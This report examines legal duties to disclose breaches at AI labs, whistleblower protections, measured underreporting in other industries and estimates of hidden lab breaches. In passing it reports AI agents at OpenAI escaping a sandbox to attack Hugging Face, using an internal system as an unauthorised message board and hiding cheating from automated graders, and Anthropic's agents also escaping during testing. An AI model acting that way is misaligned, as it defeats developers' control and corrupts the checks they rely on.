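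The searches were also unsuited to finding theft by employees, because a transcript of an agent's work would not show an employee copying a training recipe to a personal account. To find that, a lab would have to search the kind of upload logs that Google checked in December 2023, and do so for employees nobody yet suspects.

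## What the law requires labs to report and protects staff for revealing

As far as the public record shows, American law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about its breach in 2023, and it probably did not require Google to report the theft it suffered either. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws aimed at AI labs, but these probably would not require a lab to report a repeat of either case. The state laws mostly require reports only after a death, an injury or an enormous loss, and both cases were thefts of information.

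### What OpenAI and Google had to report at the time

The United States has no general law requiring the victim of a crime to report it to the police. OpenAI's executives did not call the FBI, and they were legally required to report the breach only if a more specific law applied.

Every state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. California's law, the most relevant one for both companies, covers specified kinds of unencrypted personal information, such as a name with a Social Security number or an email address with its password, but not training methods. OpenAI's executives said the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, so the law would have applied only if the forum contained covered information about employees, whom it also protects.

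The chip designs that Ding took were not personal data, but some of the 66 files he uploaded in December 2023 contained information about Google employees. If that information included Social Security numbers, and not just names and job titles, Google would have had to notify those employees. The law could therefore have required a notice about these 66 files but none about the thousand files on Google's AI chips and data centres.

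US securities rules focus on harm to investors. In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring listed companies to describe a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule did not cover the intrusion at OpenAI, which was a private company and was breached before the rule was adopted.

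Google's parent company, Alphabet, was listed. The rule began to apply to large companies on 18 December 2023, and Google discovered Ding's main theft eleven days later. The public learned of the theft from the indictment, but Alphabet did not necessarily break the rule. Its revenue that year was more than $300 billion, and Ding had not built a competing product, so Alphabet could reasonably have judged the theft immaterial. The rule therefore requires less disclosure from the largest companies, since the same theft might well be material to a company whose value depends on a few AI models.

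A third law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, requires companies in important sectors to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. The requirement does not apply until CISA completes a rule that it did not propose until April 2024, so neither lab had to report under this law.

### The duties as they stand in December 2026

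Three newer sets of rules apply specifically to AI labs. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires labs to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and a voluntary code of practice explains how to make them.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
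|---|---|---|---|---|
| State data-breach laws (California's as the example) | An unauthorised person acquires specified personal data | 30 days from discovery | The people affected, plus the attorney general if there are more than 500 Californians | Yes, in the larger cases |
| SEC rule | A "material" cybersecurity incident at a listed company | 4 business days from the decision that it is material | The SEC | Yes |
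| Critical-infrastructure law | A "substantial" cyber incident at a covered company, once CISA's final rule is in force | 72 hours | CISA | No |
| SB 53 | Theft of model weights that "results in death or bodily injury", or one of three other kinds of incident | 15 days from discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised totals, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | The same four kinds of incident | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Only anonymised totals, from 2028 |
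| EU AI Act and code | A "serious incident"; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission and national authorities | No |

Both state laws also require a lab to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If the two central cases happened again today, the answers would be as follows.

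| Law | The OpenAI intrusion | The Google theft |
|---|---|---|
| State data-breach laws | No, unless the messages contained the specified personal data | Not for the chip designs; possibly for the 66 files |
| SEC rule | Only if OpenAI were listed and the incident material | Only if Alphabet judged it material |
| Critical-infrastructure law | Possibly, under a final rule that covered OpenAI | Possibly, though less clearly, because Ding was allowed to open the files |
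| SB 53 | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably not | Probably not |

As written, the critical-infrastructure law comes closest to covering the two cases. CISA's proposed rule includes information technology among its sectors and counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as an incident, even if no one is hurt. CISA later set May 2026 as its target for the final rule. A lab would have to report under the law only if that rule is in force and covers the company.

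The SEC rule applies to Google and Meta because Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are both publicly listed. It applies to a privately held lab only once the lab or a parent company lists its shares. A listing by a company like OpenAI would matter more than it appears to in the table, because investors in a company that sells little except AI would have good reason to care about a stolen training method.

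#### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

The two state laws are weakest in how they treat model weights. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's most capable model and used them secretly for a year. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), would not require the lab to report the theft if nobody had been killed or injured. If the stolen copy later contributed to a death, the lab might have no way of knowing.

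Legislators in both states had considered wider definitions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident in SB 53 to those that "actually result in harm". New York's original bill, on the State Senate's website, required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" and included the theft of model weights in its list of incidents. Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopted California's wording.

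Neither law's definition mentions confidential information other than weights, such as algorithmic secrets or chip designs. A lab could therefore lose all its unpublished training methods without having to report the loss to either state.

Both laws also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, a model as capable and dangerous as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about an eighth of that two years later and fall outside both laws. California has anticipated this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition.

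The penalties in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and they are small for companies of that size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

#### What the published totals will show

Neither state law requires a published count of incident reports before 2027. California must produce its first anonymised summary from 1 January 2027, and New York's follows a year later, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Each SEC filing is public, so anyone can count them, but they cover only material incidents at listed companies.

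California's first total could easily be zero, which would mean only that the state had reviewed no incidents that met its definition. Any number of secrets could still have been stolen. The attorney general's separate yearly count of reports from lab employees may be more informative, because employees can also report that a lab has broken its published safety rules.

### Why the July 2026 attack appears to fall outside SB 53

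The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of the California law. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

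The first plainly does not apply. The attack meets the third's requirement of a loss of control, but not its requirement of an injury. The second partly fits, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but the risk must also be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack's known consequences are far below those thresholds, and the law does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage.

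KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to the lack of death, injury or catastrophic harm, and adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The article leaves out most of the fourth category and overstates the exclusion, which covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

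OpenAI might therefore have had a duty to report under the fourth category. Its agents used an internal system as an unauthorised message board and sometimes hid their cheating from automated graders. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the agents did not tamper with the monitoring logs and that nothing they did made a catastrophe materially more likely. That argument would probably succeed, but the question is closer than most coverage suggests.

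The public cannot check how OpenAI interpreted the law, because the state keeps the reports confidential. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, who could include the Office of Emergency Services. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but thought there was more work to do.

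### The European rules and inquiries

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the Commission and national authorities (*Recital 115*). Theft of confidential information does not fit the definition of a serious incident well. The definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

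The code of practice goes further and requires labs to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights, within five days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The theft of a complete model could therefore require a report in the EU but not in California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the code then requires an account of the chain of events and the root cause, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

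Even this category would probably not cover the two central cases, because it concerns incidents involving a lab's model. The 2023 hacker read staff messages, and Ding copied designs for hardware and the software that runs it. A regulator could argue that a serious breach of a lab's network is enough, but that would be a strained reading of the text.

Signing the code is optional. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that signatories comply with the Act, so signatories don't have to prove it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta could therefore try to rely on the Act's narrower definition.

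#### Where the inquiries stand

The Commission gained the power to enforce these provisions on 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission says its panel of independent scientific experts held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

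Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient. The office's questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

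The next step would be formal proceedings, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, although Constantin's and Stanciuc's headlines refer to investigations and probes.

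The main legal obstacle to applying the Act is its exemption for research. Both labs' agents escaped during testing, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers testing. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI may have a weaker claim to the exemption than Anthropic. KQED quotes OpenAI as attributing the attack to "GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on sale. An exemption for work done before a model reaches the market would fit the pre-release model better than Sol.

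The inquiries could uncover more than the reporting rules do, because the Commission can ask about incidents that labs didn't have to report. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But the public may never see the labs' answers to the Commission.

### What employees may reveal, and to whom

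When a lab can lawfully keep a breach secret, the public may depend on an employee to reveal it, as with the 2023 intrusion. No American law clearly protects an AI lab employee who tells a newspaper about such a breach.

SB 53 forbids labs from punishing employees for reporting dangers, or making them sign contracts that would prevent such reports. The protection applies only to employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has violated the law's safety and transparency rules. It covers only reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or fix the problem.

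An employee who reported the theft of model weights would have a fairly good claim to protection under SB 53. The law requires large labs to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow those practices, so a theft may show that the lab broke its own rules. Stolen weights could also help someone build a biological weapon, which is one of the catastrophic risks the law covers. The employee might be protected for reporting a theft that the lab itself had no duty to report.

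An employee who revealed the theft of a training method would have a weaker claim to protection than one who revealed the theft of model weights. Labs' published security practices only have to cover weights, and a stolen method leads less directly to a specific and substantial danger.

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all employees who report suspected violations of law to the government or to someone with authority over them. Its text does not require the employer to be the one breaking the law. An OpenAI employee who had told the FBI about the 2023 intrusion would have had a reasonable claim to protection, since hacking is a crime. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act would also have helped, because it gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

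These laws are much less help to people like the two sources who spoke to the New York Times. SB 53 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures, and a lab can still use a confidentiality agreement to keep employees from talking to them. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further. It can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or when the danger to the public is imminent. But it covers only suspected violations, and it probably does little for an engineer in San Francisco.

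The final version of New York's new RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

#### Aschenbrenner's memo under today's law

SB 53 might have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI gave him a warning for sending a security memo to board members. His team worked on controlling very capable AI, so he could argue that he was a covered employee. Board members could count as people with authority over him. A memo about badly protected weights could describe a catastrophic risk, because the law's definition includes risks from how a lab stores its models. OpenAI could contest each point.

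If Aschenbrenner won those points, he would have to show only that his protected report probably contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and a court would expect it to support that with documents.

The law also requires large labs to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every three months. An employee with concerns like Aschenbrenner's could now reach the board without going around managers. The requirement covers only the dangers and violations that SB 53 protects employees for reporting, so a complaint about stolen chip designs might not qualify.

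### Should the public be told?

California's legislature said it kept the reports secret because disclosure could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". Publicizing a breach might reveal a flaw that other attackers could use before the lab fixes it. This risk justifies delaying disclosure until the flaw is fixed, but not withholding it permanently. OpenAI took about 14 hours to fix the problems Hacktron found, and Hacktron published its account about seven weeks later, with no known harm.

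Publicity can also warn the thief, as it could have in the Google case. Google discovered the main theft on Friday 29 December 2023. If Alphabet had decided that day that the theft was material, the SEC rule would have required a public filing by 5 January. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight to Beijing. Ding already knew that Google had cut off his network access, but a public filing could have led him to destroy evidence or leave early. The rule allows a delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, but Alphabet would have needed that decision within days.

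The objection that publicity makes labs less candid is harder to answer. If every discovery meant a week of bad headlines, some labs would search their old logs less and so have less to report, and nobody outside could tell. New York's deadline partly addresses this because it starts once a lab knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if the lab hasn't formally concluded that it has, but the deadline doesn't require the lab to look for incidents.

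Confidential reporting to an authority answers much of this argument for secrecy. An agency can keep a flaw secret until the lab has fixed it, and hold back the news until the police have made an arrest. Google told the FBI quickly, and the public heard nothing for more than two months, which gave investigators time to work. An agency can also make reporting less frightening. Under the EU's rules, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

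In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. If OpenAI had only reported secretly to a state office, Anthropic might never have looked. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's law lets officials share them with other government bodies. Neither law expressly provides for warning other labs.

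Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the Office of Emergency Services. If the agency received a report of a serious breach and did nothing, the public could not tell from an anonymised yearly total.

A rule could combine the two approaches by requiring labs to report any serious theft of weights or other secrets promptly and confidentially. After 90 days, the lab would have to disclose publicly only that the theft had occurred, unless an authority asked for more time. In the Google case, the 90 days would have ended on 28 March 2024, three weeks after the indictment, so the rule would not have hindered the investigation. OpenAI would have had to disclose its intrusion by the end of July 2023, about eleven months before the New York Times reported it.

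## Measured underreporting of breaches in other industries

The law doesn't require AI labs to disclose most thefts of their secrets. Researchers have measured how often companies in other industries, given a similar choice, don't report breaches. The clearest results concern ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They suggest that roughly 20% to 35% of victims go to the police, with lower rates among small companies. But ransomware victims nearly always know that something has happened, so these rates leave out thefts that nobody notices.

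### Ransomware victims who told the police

For seven months from July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the control panel of the ransomware group Hive and could see whom the group had attacked, whether or not the victims had told anyone. FBI director Christopher Wray said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported potential problems to law enforcement, according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023).

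Wray gave the figure at a press conference, without explaining how it was calculated or how many victims it covered. The FBI had offered more than 1,300 victims the keys to unlock their files. If Wray meant those victims, about 260 had reported the attack and 1,040 had not. The true reporting rate may be higher, because victims abroad could have called their own police without the FBI knowing, and a victim the FBI had already contacted had less reason to report. Most of the victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), so few resembled an AI lab.

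A Dutch study documents its method much better. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combined three lists of businesses attacked in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022: police reports, the records of a company that helps victims recover, and the websites where criminals name victims who refuse to pay. Together the lists contained 477 separate attacks.

Researchers can use the overlap between lists of victims to estimate how many attacks are on none of them. Suppose the criminals' websites name 40 victims, and 20 of them are also in police records. If named victims are as likely as other victims to call the police, the police probably know about half of all victims, so 100 police reports would imply about 200 attacks. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists first used it to count animals. In practice, victims on one list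 are often more or less likely than others to be on another, and a third list lets researchers allow for some of these connections.

| Company size | Attacks on at least one list | Estimated total | Share on any list | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (251 or more employees) | 57 | 138 | 41% | 35% |
| Medium (51–250) | 88 | 219 | 40% | 34% |
| Small (1–50) | 332 | 2,705 | 12% | 11% |

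The study's abstract describes the 41% and 40% as attacks reported to the police, but these figures include attacks that appear only on the other two lists. The last column shows police reports separately, using the study's counts.

Meurs and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for small companies is too uncertain to use. For large companies, the margin of error puts the share on any list between 32% and 51%, and the choice of statistical model matters even more. The share falls to about 25% if the model allows for a link between police reports and the criminals' websites. Each model fits better on one of two standard measures. Meurs and colleagues prefer the model that gives 41%, partly because the other gives almost the same result when they leave out small companies.

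Reporting also seems to depend on how much an attack disrupts the victim. Meurs and colleagues cite reporting rates of only 2.8% to 5.1% for DeadBolt, ransomware that mainly hit individuals and small businesses. They suggest that larger companies report more often because attacks disrupt their operations or because their insurers require it. Neither reason applies strongly to a stolen training method, since the lab can keep working.

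### What companies say they reported

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked 2,112 businesses about breaches and attacks in the previous 12 months. It found that 43% had identified at least one, and 40% of those businesses had reported their most disruptive one to somebody outside the company.

Very few businesses with a breach told the authorities. Among the 204 that told someone other than an IT provider or parent company, 26% told their bank, 9% told Action Fraud (the national service for reporting fraud and cybercrime), 6% told the police and 5% told their customers. Even if no business told both Action Fraud and the police, at most 6% of all businesses with a breach told either of the two.

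These rates are low mostly because the incidents were minor. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0. Among businesses that did not report, 72% said the incident was not significant enough. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how companies handle a serious theft. But in DSIT's longer interviews, breaches of personal data and large financial losses seemed to be the main reasons for reporting. OpenAI's executives applied a similar test to the 2023 intrusion.

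Surveys of this kind also depend on honest answers, and people are poor judges of what they would do. In *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*, most respondents who had never been victims said they would contact the police when presented with a fictional attack, but fewer than one in three real victims had done so. Some of those who didn't report had solved the problem themselves or with outside help, and others thought the police could do nothing. A lab with a large security team could easily decide not to report for the same reasons, whatever its policy on calling the FBI.

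### Attacks that companies hid from investors

Share prices offer an indirect way to study attacks that companies hide. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015 and sorted them by how the news came out:

- In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
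- In 47 cases, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing, and then an outsider discovered the attack.
- In 86 cases, an outsider discovered the attack and the company treated it as immaterial.

Outsiders therefore exposed nearly half of the attacks. In the month after the news, share prices fell an average of 0.72% relative to the market when the company had disclosed the attack, and 3.56% when it had withheld the information. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies hide their more severe attacks.

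That is plausible, but at least part of the gap has another possible explanation. Severe attacks are harder to hide, because customers notice missing money and hackers boast about large thefts. Even if companies chose at random which attacks to hide, the hidden ones that later came out would tend to be the severe ones. Investors may also have punished the companies for the concealment itself, an effect that Amir and colleagues try to separate out.

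The study's best-known number, 40%, is easy to mistake for the share of attacks that companies withhold. It is actually an estimate of how strongly investors must already suspect an attack before managers will disclose it. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If managers disclose an attack, the share price falls by the damage it did.
2. If they say nothing, investors still mark the price down a little, by the probability that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage of hidden attacks.
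3. Managers disclose only when the first loss is smaller, so at the threshold the two losses are equal.
4. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the threshold is twice the average, or 1.44%.
5. Dividing 1.44% by the 3.56% fall for hidden attacks gives a probability of about 40%.

The result is fragile because the 0.72% fall it starts from is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The idea that companies disclose a breach when outsiders already suspect one is more convincing than the number, and OpenAI's behaviour fits it. In 2023 the company kept quiet about an intrusion that nobody outside seems to have suspected, but it promptly announced its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which already had evidence pointing to OpenAI. These two decisions, made three years apart, could have many other explanations.

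Companies often justify their silence by calling an attack immaterial. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' own CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the study, suggests that the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. Clear legal duties do seem to affect how managers behave. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it.

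### How often outsiders notice first

A company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The best regularly published figures on who notices intrusions come from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025.

| Who alerted the company | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
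| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Thieves who want to use a lab's secrets have no reason to contact the lab. Excluding cases where the attacker contacted the victim, outsiders raised the alarm in about 40% of the investigations.

Mandiant sells investigations and security products, and its sample consists of organisations that knew they had a problem and called the company in. The sample therefore excludes intrusions that nobody notices. The true share of intrusions that companies catch themselves must be lower than 52% in any population where some go unnoticed.

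The same problem affects Mandiant's figures for how long intruders stay hidden, because they omit intrusions that are still running, which may well be the longest. The median was 14 days overall but 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans were hired as IT workers. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a tool that gives hackers a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average.

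Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, which is too short to trace how such an intruder got in. Google discovered the main series of uploads in Ding's theft 241 days after the last one. With 90-day logs, its investigators would have found only the December files they already knew about.

Outsiders who notice a problem also need a way to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products had no reporting channel. The leading labs probably do better, because model developers typically had some of the most explicit policies on AI flaws. The lack of channels may matter more at the smaller companies that supply those labs.

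### What official reports and news databases miss

Mandatory reporting does not prevent underreporting if the rules cover the wrong kind of harm. In the UK, operators of essential services such as hospitals and water companies must report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of their services. In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) used freedom-of-information requests to count the reports regulators received in 2024. They found 30 cybersecurity incidents, while the National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 significant ones in its 2024 reporting year.

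The two counts differ in scope, so they do not show that companies reported a third of what they should have. The centre's count covered September 2023 to August 2024 and was not limited to essential services or to attacks that interrupted them. Five of the 30 reports also concerned the same breach at a supplier to Scottish health boards.

All five healthcare attacks in England that met the reporting threshold were ransomware, whereas 36% of the attacks that Ali and Hicks found in advisories from the US agency CISA involved espionage. CISA chooses which attacks to publicise, so its figure is not representative either, but the difference is expected because a threshold based on interrupted services covers ransomware but not spies who copy files without disrupting services. California's and New York's AI laws have a similar weakness, since they mostly require reports only after physical harm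 or very large losses.

Researchers without access to official reports often rely on databases built from news stories. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, with the chance depending on the company's revenue, industry and the type of incident. Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022), in *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, attribute much of the underreporting to fear for companies' reputations. News coverage also favours incidents that outsiders can see. In one collection of 2,431 publicised events that Ali and Hicks review, about 18% were defaced web pages or hijacked social media accounts.

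#### The study of 1,901 AI incidents

The largest study of what companies disclose about AI also depends on news coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,001 incidents in which an AI system contributed to harm, taken from three public databases. It also uses 18,229 filings by 328 companies to US securities regulators. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after.

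The researchers used AI models to sort the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types, and checked samples by hand. They then compared each incident with the risks in the company's filings. If a chatbot gave someone false information, for example, they checked whether the company had warned investors about false information from its AI. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

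This result does not show that companies conceal 98% of AI incidents, because every incident was already in a public database. Companies have to tell investors only what is financially important, and a misleading search result rarely is for a company the size of Alphabet. The criteria for a match are also loose, since a general warning counts even if it is unrelated to the particular incident.

The study reveals even less about breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are outside the sample because they are private companies that do not make these filings, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases collect harm that AI systems cause, so a theft like Ding's would not normally qualify. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases rely on media coverage and miss unreported incidents, which would include any intrusion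 a lab kept quiet.

The 1.7% is still evidence that companies seldom mention an event in their filings, even when it is already public. Searching the filings of Alphabet or Meta is therefore a poor way to look for breaches.

### How far the findings apply to AI labs

None of these studies measures the theft of trade secrets separately. Amir and colleagues come closest, but they put stolen intellectual property in the same category as attacks that take services offline. About three-quarters of their cases involved confidential information such as card numbers, passwords and medical records. American breach laws mostly concern personal data, so companies had a legal reason to disclose many of those cases. A lab that lost a training method would not have the same reason. Disclosure rates from such samples are therefore probably higher than the rate for stolen trade secrets.

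The ransomware reporting rates are probably too high for AI labs as well, even for thefts that a lab has noticed. A hospital that cannot open its patient records needs help urgently, and the FBI had decryption keys for Hive's victims. A lab has less to gain from reporting a stolen training method, because the police cannot undo what the thief has learned. It has more reason to report when it knows who the thief is and wants to stop them, as Google did when it went to the FBI about Ding. For intrusions by unknown outsiders, 20% to 35% looks closer to an upper limit than to a typical reporting rate.

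Detection is harder to judge. The leading labs have larger and more skilled security teams than most of the organisations in these studies, and they can use their own models to search logs. They also attract more capable attackers, and Mandiant's espionage cases took far longer to discover than the average intrusion. The first difference should make breaches easier to detect and the second should make them harder to detect, but the studies do not show which has the larger effect. Security expertise does not guarantee quick detection. Google already owned Mandiant when Ding began uploading files, or acquired it soon afterwards, and still took 587 days to discover the theft.

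The ransomware rates also measure what victims told the police. The public usually hears less, and may hear it later, as in Ding's case. But labs attract far more attention from journalists than most ransomware victims do, which makes a breach more likely to become public if many employees know about it. That attention may make little difference if only a few members of the security team know.

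## Estimating how many lab breaches stay hidden

Researchers who study ransomware can estimate how many attacks go unreported because they have several lists of victims to compare. For AI labs there are only the public cases. The simplest way to get from these to a total is to divide by the chance that a breach becomes public:

N ≈ K / (d × s)

Here N is the total number of breaches and K is the number that are public. The chance that a lab detects a breach is d, and the chance that a detected breach later becomes public is s. If labs detect half of their breaches and a fifth of those become public, there are about ten breaches in total for each public one.

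If the OpenAI intrusion and the Google theft are the only cases, K is 2. The last column below divides the total among five labs and the two years in which these breaches began.

| Share that becomes public (d × s) | Estimated total | Still hidden | Breaches per lab per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 98 | 10 |

None of these totals is absurd. Ten breaches per lab per year would be shocking if each were the theft of a training method, but not if the count includes every departing employee who kept some confidential files.

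The answer therefore depends on d and s, and two public cases are almost no help in estimating either. If we borrow s from other industries, using the 20% of ransomware victims who went to the police, and guess that d, the chance of detection, is 50%, the total comes to 20. But the 20% measures reports to the police, not to the public.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. Even if we knew that each breach had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, two public cases would be consistent with any total from 3 to about 70 breaches, at the 95% confidence level.

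Including later cases also makes the value of K open to dispute. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes the Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI as part of a bug-hunting programme, which would make it closer to an authorised test than a breach. But OpenAI's programme excluded the forum where the researchers started, so there is a good argument for counting the break-in as a breach. If one breach in ten becomes public, counting it adds ten to the estimated total.

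### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that a lab has to detect a breach before the public can hear of it. That is not always true. Anthropic probably learned from outsiders that people were using its restricted model, Mythos, without permission. A fuller version includes the chance, u, that an undetected breach becomes public anyway:

N ≈ K / (d × s + (1 − d) × u)

If d is 20%, s is 25% and u is 5%, the share of breaches that becomes public rises from 5% to 9%, and the estimated total based on two public cases falls from 40 breaches to 22.

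A more serious problem is that some breaches are much easier to notice than others. Suppose labs had four conspicuous breaches, each with a 50% chance of becoming public, and 100 stealthy ones, each with a chance of one in 1,000. On average, 2.1 breaches would become public. Without the stealthy breaches, the average would be 2.0. Outsiders could not tell these two situations apart, although labs had 104 breaches in one and only 4 in the other.

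Dividing by d × s gives the right total only if d × s is the average for all breaches, including those nobody knows about. The public cases are a poor guide to that average because most of them are conspicuous.

### Overlap between two lists

Capture-recapture, which Meurs and colleagues used to estimate the number of ransomware attacks in the Netherlands, doesn't require guessing d and s. It compares two lists of events, and the less they overlap, the more events are probably missing from both.

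The Chapman formula is a version for short lists. The lengths of the lists are n₁ and n₂, and m is the number of events on both:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For two invented lists, one with five breaches and one with four, the results are as follows.

| Breaches on both lists | Different breaches on the lists | Estimated total | Estimated number on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 29 | 20 |
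| 1 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

If the lists shared just one case, the estimated number of hidden breaches would fall from 20 to 6. The estimate of 29 total breaches is also much less certain than it looks, because finding no overlap sets no upper limit on the total. If the lists are independent, finding no overlap would be surprising only if the total were 11 or fewer, and it becomes more likely as the total grows.

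For the two real cases, one from the press and one from the courts, the formula gives (2 × 2) / 1 − 1 = 3, or one hidden breach. Nobody should believe this number, because the method relies on four assumptions that press and court lists do not meet:

- Both lists cover the same period and the same kind of event.
- Whoever compares the lists can tell when two entries describe the same event.
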